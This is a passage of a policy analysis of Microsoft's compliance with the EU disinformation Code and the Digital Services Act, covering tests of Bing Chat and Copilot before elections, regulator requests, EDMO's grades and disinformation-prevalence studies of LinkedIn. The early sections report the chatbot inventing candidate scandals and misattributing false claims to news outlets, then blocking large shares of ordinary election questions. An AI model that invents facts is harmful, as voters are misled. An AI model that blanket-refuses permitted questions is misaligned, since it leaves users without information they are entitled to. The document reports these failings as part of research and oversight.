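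The first large test was *Generative AI and elections* (2023), by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics. The two organisations, which investigate the effects of algorithms, tested Bing Chat between 21 August and 2 October 2023, before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. Political scientists, journalists and other experts helped them write questions that voters might ask. The researchers used automated browsers with Swiss and German internet addresses to ask the chatbot these questions. They had prepared 3,515 questions, but Bing's defences against automated use limited them to 867. They collected 5,759 answers, of which 13 people assessed 1,374.

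Of these, 420 answers (31 per cent) contained a factual error, 538 (39 per cent) were evasive and 416 (30 per cent) were accurate. The share of accurate answers is low partly because an otherwise correct answer counted as evasive if it carried a warning that the information might change. The factual errors are harder to excuse, and included wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, more than a year after he had retired from politics. It also attributed false claims to news outlets that had reported the facts correctly.

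The error rate was 37 per cent in German, 24 per cent in French and 20 per cent in English. The French rate was lower than the German rate only because the chatbot evaded 58 per cent of the French questions. The answers did not improve as the elections approached and more information became available.

Microsoft responded that it had corrected some of the answers, and recommended the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics. The default was still "Balanced", which most people were probably using. A month later, the researchers repeated the questions they had shown Microsoft, added 14 that it had not seen, and found little change.

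On 14 March 2024, the Commission asked Bing and seven other services how they managed the risks of generative AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024), the services had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and until 26 April for the rest. A senior EU official quoted in Agence Europe's *In response to Commission, major digital platforms detail measures to limit disinformation* was mainly worried about a deepfake spreading on a massive scale.

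That same week, Democracy Reporting International was testing whether chatbots could explain how to vote. For *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024), it put ten questions to Copilot, Google's Gemini and two versions of ChatGPT in ten languages, each paired with an EU country. Copilot answered all 100 questions. Twelve answers were incorrect, 15 partly correct and 73 acceptable. The marking was lenient, since a vague answer passed if nothing in it was wrong.

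Copilot did worse on practical questions than it did overall. On the five questions about registration, voting from abroad, postal voting, the time of the results and complaints, 21 of its 50 answers were at least partly wrong, compared with 6 of 50 on the rest, which included questions about which party to support. Copilot generally avoided taking sides, but it wrongly told French voters that they could vote by post. Democracy Reporting International argued that such errors could deter people from voting or make them miss a deadline, and that they were at odds with the companies' promises on safe design under the Code.

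### The Commission's second request, and what Microsoft changed

The Commission was not satisfied with Bing's reply to its first request for information, so on 17 May it issued a legally binding one (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). It demanded internal documents and data that Bing had not disclosed about Copilot in Bing and its image generator. The Commission suspected that Bing had breached the DSA in its handling of three risks: false answers from AI, the rapid spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation of the service that could mislead voters.

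Microsoft had to reply to the Commission's request by 27 May, ten days before voting began. If it missed the deadline, the Commission could fine it up to 1 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover and add periodic penalties. The Commission could also open formal proceedings after studying the reply. It stressed that the request did not prejudge any further steps, so the request indicates that the Commission suspected a breach but is not a finding that Bing broke the law.

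By then Microsoft had begun to restrict the chatbot. On 22 and 24 May, Democracy Reporting International repeated the five practical questions in the same ten languages for *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (2024). Copilot now refused to answer 20 of the 50 questions, including all those in English and Portuguese, and referred users to ordinary Bing search.

| Test of Bing Chat or Copilot | Answers assessed | Wrong or partly wrong | Refused or evasive |
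|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, Aug–Oct 2023 | 1,374 | 420 (31%) | 538 (39%) |
| Democracy Reporting International, March 2024, all questions | 100 | 27 (27%) | 0 |
| The five practical questions, March 2024 | 50 | 21 (42%) | 0 |
| The five practical questions, May 2024 | 50 | 11 (22%) | 20 (40%) |

The share of wrong or partly wrong answers almost halved between March and May, but mostly because Copilot answered fewer questions. Of its 30 answers in May, 11 (37 per cent) were at least partly wrong, not much better than the 42 per cent in March. One German answer named the wrong authority and deadline for challenging the election result, because Copilot had relied on an article about elections to staff councils in German companies.

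Refusing to answer still made sense as a short-term remedy. A voter who got no answer from Copilot could find official information through Bing's ordinary results, which already had links and banners leading to it. Google's Gemini went further and refused all 50 questions. Democracy Reporting International now called the remaining errors "disinformation", arguing that a company that knows about false answers and does not act accepts their spread. This seems too harsh on Microsoft, which had acted, though unevenly.

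*(S)elected Moderation*, a study by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, measured how uneven the blocking was. It came out soon after the vote and followed an investigation with the Dutch programme *Nieuwsuur*, in which chatbots had suggested spreading disinformation as a campaign strategy. Copilot blocked about half of the study's election questions, while Gemini blocked 98 per cent. For questions about the European elections, Copilot blocked 90 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Polish and 72 per cent in French, but only 28 per cent in German and below 30 per cent in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish.

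A separate filter that checks questions and answers does this kind of blocking, so Microsoft could add it without retraining the chatbot. The weak result in German is surprising, because Microsoft already knew from the 2023 test that German was a problem. Romano and colleagues attribute the new filter to the outside investigations and the Commission's request. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not show which of them mattered most. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that Copilot's safeguards in German later improved substantially, and attributes the improvement to its own research.

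In October 2024 Microsoft launched Copilot as a separate service and phased out the version inside Bing, which had given voters wrong answers. Microsoft's March 2025 report lists Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Advertising as the services it had signed up to the Code, but not the new Copilot. Bing kept other AI features, which stayed within the Code.

### Did the Tech Accord limit deepfakes?

Writing about the 2024 elections in its March 2025 report, Microsoft says it believes the Tech Accord and the companies' joint work "have contributed to the limited impact of deceptive AI-generated election content" across the EU.

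Good evidence supports the claim that the impact was limited. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company had not seen significant use of AI for disinformation campaigns in the European elections (iTnews, *Few AI deepfakes identified in EU elections, Microsoft president says*). EDMO saw no major disinformation incident just before the vote, and Science Feedback detected no "extremely acute" one. The European Board for Digital Services published a report on the elections in July 2024. Agence Europe's headline about it, *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation, according to EDPB report*, is similarly reassuring but wrongly attributes the report to the European Data Protection Board.

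None of this shows that the accord was the reason few deepfakes appeared. AI companies may have blocked them, campaigners may have had little use for them, or older forms of disinformation may have been cheaper and worked well enough. Microsoft's timeline gives some reason for doubt. Two weeks before the vote, the company wrote that deepfakes had not yet had "any meaningful impact on elections". LinkedIn had started labelling Content Credentials only days earlier, and the public campaign had begun that same week. Those two measures can hardly explain a pattern Microsoft had already observed, although filters on its image generators might have helped.

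A European Commission (2024) memo, prepared for a meeting of national election authorities that October, lists the online incidents recorded during the election period. The list can help show how much went wrong, but measuring what the companies prevented would require figures such as the number of deceptive images that AI tools refused to make, ideally compared with the same figures for tools from companies outside the accord. The figures Microsoft gives to support its claim cover training sessions and the reach of its campaign.

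EDMO also warned against treating a quiet election as a victory over disinformation. It said that disinformation works mainly by repeating the same narratives for years, and that its effect on public opinion was "quite clear" in the 2024 vote. Measures that begin a few weeks before an election can do little to counter such narratives. In January 2025, Bing and LinkedIn gave up the Code's commitments on media literacy and fact-checking, which apply all year round.

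## How regulators and researchers judged Microsoft's performance

The first official assessment of Microsoft's work under the Code was favourable. When the signatories published their baseline reports in February 2023, the Commission listed Microsoft with Google, Meta and TikTok as companies that had shown "strong commitment to the reporting". EUbusiness reported that the Commission credited them with providing unprecedented detail and with giving figures by member state for the first time. Twitter had provided little specific information, and Commission vice-president Věra Jourová said she was disappointed.

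The Commission praised how much the four companies disclosed but did not say that their measures had reduced disinformation. The examples it took from Microsoft's report did not involve Bing or LinkedIn. In December 2022, the Edge browser showed EU users 84,211 ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news sites. Microsoft Advertising stopped about 25,000 advertiser submissions related to the war in Ukraine.

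The second reports covered the first half of 2023. The European Commission found the data generally better but still wanted them to be "more targeted, complete and meaningful". This time it gave examples from both services. LinkedIn had blocked or restricted more than 6.7 million fake accounts in the EU, and Bing had raised or lowered sources for 798,180 search queries about the war in Ukraine.

Both figures are now hard to follow up. LinkedIn stopped publishing its table on fake accounts after it left Commitment 14. For the second half of 2025, Bing reported 43,511 queries about the war and 784,614 impressions. The 2023 figure is much closer to the second number, so it may have been a count of impressions mislabeled as queries.

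In September 2024, when the reports on the European elections came out, Jourová called the Code an "efficient instrument". The European Commission did not single out Microsoft or any other company for praise or criticism.

### EDMO's eight "Low" grades

EDMO's assessment in June 2025 was much harsher. In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) worked with researchers from EDMO's national and regional hubs to assess Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024, when all of Microsoft's 2022 commitments still applied. They graded the companies' reports on eight commitments and separately asked experts how effective the companies' work was.

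Two reviewers checked each service's report against a list of mostly yes-or-no questions. On media literacy, for example, they checked whether the service had described its campaigns in a given country and given figures such as the number of participants, and whether they could find evidence that the work had happened. They then graded each company "Low", "Partial" or "High".

Microsoft's grade was "Low" on all eight commitments. Meta and Google each had two "Low" grades, on the governance of access to sensitive data and on information for fact-checkers, and TikTok had none. The reviewers gave these reasons for Microsoft's grades:

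- On media literacy and tools for recognising disinformation, Microsoft mentioned NewsGuard, a few campaigns and AI-based detection, but gave no figures on how many people they had reached or what they had achieved.
- On the three commitments to researchers, it referred to trial programmes without making clear who could apply, what data they would get or who oversaw access.
- On the three commitments to fact-checkers, it said little about its agreements, did not show how its services used fact-checks, and described no tools for fact-checkers. The study calls Microsoft "non-compliant" on the last two points.

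These grades mostly measure what Microsoft documented. A successful campaign with no published figures would have scored badly, and a "Low" grade does not mean Microsoft did nothing. But the Code also requires companies to report on their work, and outsiders can't credit work they can't check.

Incomplete reporting is also common in the industry. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano et al., 2026) cites research on platforms' transparency reports in which 40 per cent of the actions against disinformation had an unclear geographic scope and 68 per cent had no outcome measure.

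In 2023 the Commission praised the detail in Microsoft's reporting, but EDMO found very little in the report for early 2024, partly because the two were looking for different things. The Commission welcomed the inclusion of national figures at all, while EDMO's reviewers looked for national figures on each commitment and evidence that the measures had had an effect.

Some of the survey's questions do not suit Bing. For Commitment 31, on using fact-checks, reviewers had to say whether a service labels false content, limits its visibility and notifies the people who created it. Bing hosts no posts, so it has no creators to notify. The survey also asked fact-checkers about Measure 31.1, which Bing had declined in 2022. What EDMO said about this commitment is a fairer criticism of LinkedIn than of Bing, although Bing could have reported how often it showed fact-check articles in its results.

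### What the experts had seen of Bing and LinkedIn

Between December 2024 and February 2025, 91 experts from 25 countries answered the survey. A third worked at universities, and most of the others came from news organisations, fact-checking groups, media literacy organisations and NGOs. The study's overall ratings for Microsoft's work were "poor" for users and fact-checkers and "very poor" for researchers. Google's rating was "good" in all three areas.

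The experts also listed 103 tools, partnerships and agreements that they knew of or took part in, and few of them involved Microsoft.

| Collaborations listed | Facebook | Instagram | Google Search | YouTube | TikTok | Bing | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Research | 11 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact-checking | 18 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
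| **Total** | **37** | **26** | **17** | **6** | **10** | **6** | **1** |

Microsoft therefore received a "very poor" rating for research because none of the researchers listed any of its data, and the study records its quality as "N/A". This is still a bad result for a company that had promised to help researchers, but it reflects Microsoft's reach rather than the quality of its data. LinkedIn's "very poor" rating for media literacy activities has the same problem, since nobody named any.

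Bing's results are more mixed. The experts listed as many fact-checking agreements with Bing as with Google Search or TikTok. They rated their overall experience of Bing's agreements as "fair", although a table in the study lists it as "fair/poor" and the quality of the cooperation as "poor". Bing's one media literacy partnership, in France, was rated "excellent", the top rating. With numbers this small, one partner's opinion can decide the result.

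A joint grade for Microsoft obscures these differences. All four fact-checking agreements were with Bing, so the "poor" rating for fact-checking reflects the experience of Bing's partners and the absence of LinkedIn partners among the respondents. An annex with separate notes on each service shows a similar contrast in support for research. Bing offered several open datasets, including one of coronavirus searches, and had a programme for qualified researchers. The reviewers found nothing comparable at LinkedIn, where the research they noted was not open to outsiders. Yet in the main text they report no evidence of structured research support at Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with the annex's entry on Bing.

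The study has other weaknesses. Only 21 of the answers on media literacy were usable, and they came from 14 countries. The respondents belonged to or worked with EDMO's network, and some of their organisations could benefit from the funding and partnerships that the study recommends. Microsoft announced its withdrawal from many commitments while the survey was running, which may have influenced later answers about its earlier work. TikTok's media literacy grade is also inconsistent, appearing as "High" in the summary and "Partial" in the chapter.

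Correcting for these problems would not turn Microsoft's eight "Low" grades into good ones. Botan and Meyer themselves make a more important qualification, that readers should consider Microsoft's weak result alongside the "specific risk-profile of its services". If there is little disinformation on LinkedIn, fact-checkers have less reason to work with it, and a short list of partners is less worrying.

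### How much disinformation is on LinkedIn?

LinkedIn's main stated reason for leaving most of the Code's measures in 2025 was that it was low-risk. Structural indicators, which estimate how common disinformation is, provide evidence from outside the company for testing that claim.

The signatories chose the company TrustLab to run a first trial in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, which the Commission announced alongside the second reports in 2023. According to Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), TrustLab failed to measure prevalence, meaning the share of disinformation in what people see. It searched for terms linked to disinformation and counted how many of the results were false. That shows how easily people can find falsehoods if they look for them, but most people on a social network scroll through a feed that the platform has chosen.

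Science Feedback and its partners tried to measure prevalence in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They collected posts from March and April 2025 on six platforms about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. From these they drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, with a post with a million views 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000. One fact-checker assessed all the posts in each country's sample, and a second checked a fifth of them. The two agreed in 87.5 per cent of cases.

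The researchers calculated prevalence by dividing the number of false or misleading posts by the total number of false, credible and unverifiable posts. The unverifiable posts are mostly opinions. A second, broader measure adds abusive posts and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without making an outright false claim. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) repeated the measurements for October 2025.

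| Platform | False or misleading, spring 2025 | October 2025 | With borderline and abusive posts, spring 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 2.3% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| Instagram | 8.0% | 7.7% | 18.8% | 16.2% |
| X | 10.6% | 10.6% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12.3% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| Facebook | 13.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 33.6% |
| TikTok | 20.2% | 25.0% | 34.1% | 43.2% |

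LinkedIn had by far the lowest figures both times. Its fall on the broader measure is clearer than its apparent improvement on false posts, where the margins of error overlap (1.3 to 3.2 per cent in spring and 0.5 to 1.5 per cent in October).

Amarasinghe and colleagues reanalysed the spring data and put LinkedIn at 1.3 per cent before correcting for fact-checkers' mistakes, and at 1.7 per cent (range 0.9 to 2.6) after allowing for all the sources of error they studied. Their team overlaps with Science Feedback's, so the reanalysis checks the statistics but is not an independent replication. It also shows how sensitive such low figures are to a few posts that fact-checkers could judge differently.

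The comparison with other platforms probably makes LinkedIn look better than it should. LinkedIn supplied a random sample of more than 1.2 million public posts each time, and the researchers removed those unrelated to public affairs. For the other five platforms, they had to find posts by searching for about 100 keywords per language. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and half were common in misleading claims, such as "climate scam". Searching for terms of the second kind is likely to turn up more falsehoods than a random sample would. Weighting by views only partly corrects for this.

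However, other evidence supports the same conclusion and does not depend on how the researchers sampled posts for the table. In the first study, sources that repeatedly spread falsehoods were 80 per cent less likely than credible sources to have an active LinkedIn account. In the second study, such sources received about ten times as many reactions per post as credible ones on X, relative to follower count, but there was no statistically significant difference on LinkedIn. It seems safe to conclude that LinkedIn carries less disinformation than the other platforms, at least in these four countries.

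That supports LinkedIn's description of its platform but only part of its argument for leaving the Code. The researchers measured the disinformation that remained on LinkedIn while its moderators, with help from outside fact-checkers, were removing false posts, so the result cannot show how much there would be without that work. Disinformation did not visibly increase in the months after LinkedIn withdrew its commitments, which fits with LinkedIn's statement that its existing measures would remain in effect.

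The October figures also bear on the unexplained 74 per cent fall in LinkedIn's removals during 2025. If LinkedIn had stopped catching large numbers of widely seen falsehoods, their share should have risen, but it did not. However, the fall amounted to about 9,400 posts and other items across the European Economic Area, and if most of them had few views, leaving them online would hardly have changed that share.

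Science Feedback found no AI-generated images or videos among the false posts in its LinkedIn sample. The sample included so few false posts that this is weak evidence that LinkedIn has no problem with false AI-generated content.

### LinkedIn's help for researchers

LinkedIn's cooperation with this project contrasts with EDMO's description of a company that does little for researchers. In December 2024, Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts under the DSA's rules on access to public data. Only LinkedIn provided one, and it did so again for the second study. X refused, and TikTok and YouTube eventually offered other forms of access that did not allow random sampling.

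LinkedIn provided this data after the period that EDMO assessed, and under a law rather than the voluntary Code, so the two findings can both be right. This is the most favourable evidence on Microsoft's dealings with researchers. The data was also more useful than the datasets on jobs and skills that LinkedIn describes in its own reports.

In January 2026 Science Feedback asked each platform which accounts earned revenue from their posts and how much. None, including LinkedIn, had replied by the time it published its report in March. LinkedIn shares advertising revenue with some publishers and individual creators. The few it has named publicly are mostly credible, such as *Der Spiegel*, but Science Feedback could not check the rest.

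(It also writes that LinkedIn, unlike other platforms, did not leave any of the measures against funding disinformation in early 2025. This appears to be a mistake, since LinkedIn's form drops nine of its 13 measures on ad placements.)

### No comparable figure for Bing

Science Feedback did not study Bing, although Microsoft reports that it had about 172 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2026. LinkedIn's good results are not evidence of how Bing performs, because Bing has different content and a different way of choosing what people see.

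Science Feedback's method depends on posts and their views, so it would not work for Bing. Microsoft repeats in its March 2026 report on the Code that Bing users do not share disinformation with one another, but a search engine can still put a false page at the top of its results. TrustLab's approach was a poor way to measure what people see in a feed, but it would suit Bing well because people use Bing by searching. Researchers could enter the same queries in every EU language and count how many of the top results were false.

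The tests of Bing's chatbot before the 2024 elections came closest to this, but they covered AI answers to voters' questions, not ordinary search results. Microsoft says in its DSA report for early 2026 that it tracks the error rates of the filters that check searches and prompts, including how often they block too much or too little, but it does not publish the rates there.

### What an audit can add

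EDMO's reviewers had to rely on Microsoft's public reports and whatever evidence they could find to confirm them. An auditor appointed under the DSA can also examine a company's internal records. But in the Bing audit report that Microsoft (2024) published, the auditor gave no opinion on codes of conduct because Bing had no legal duty to comply with one during the audit period.

Adherence to the Code became part of the yearly audit on 1 July 2025. By then Microsoft had withdrawn from most of the eight commitments on which EDMO had graded it. Bing kept measures under two of them, on access to data and on cooperation with researchers. LinkedIn, which had complained that some measures were too vague to audit, kept measures only under the commitment on cooperation with researchers. Even an audit that found no faults would therefore not address most of EDMO's criticism.

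The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared DSA audit reports across the industry and found that results were steadily improving but that companies still had trouble with content moderation and transparency reporting. An audit of Microsoft would be most useful where its public reports are weakest. LinkedIn gives two explanations of how it assigns removals to countries, and an auditor could establish which is correct. An auditor could also establish why Bing reports almost no interventions on the war in Ukraine for half of the member states.
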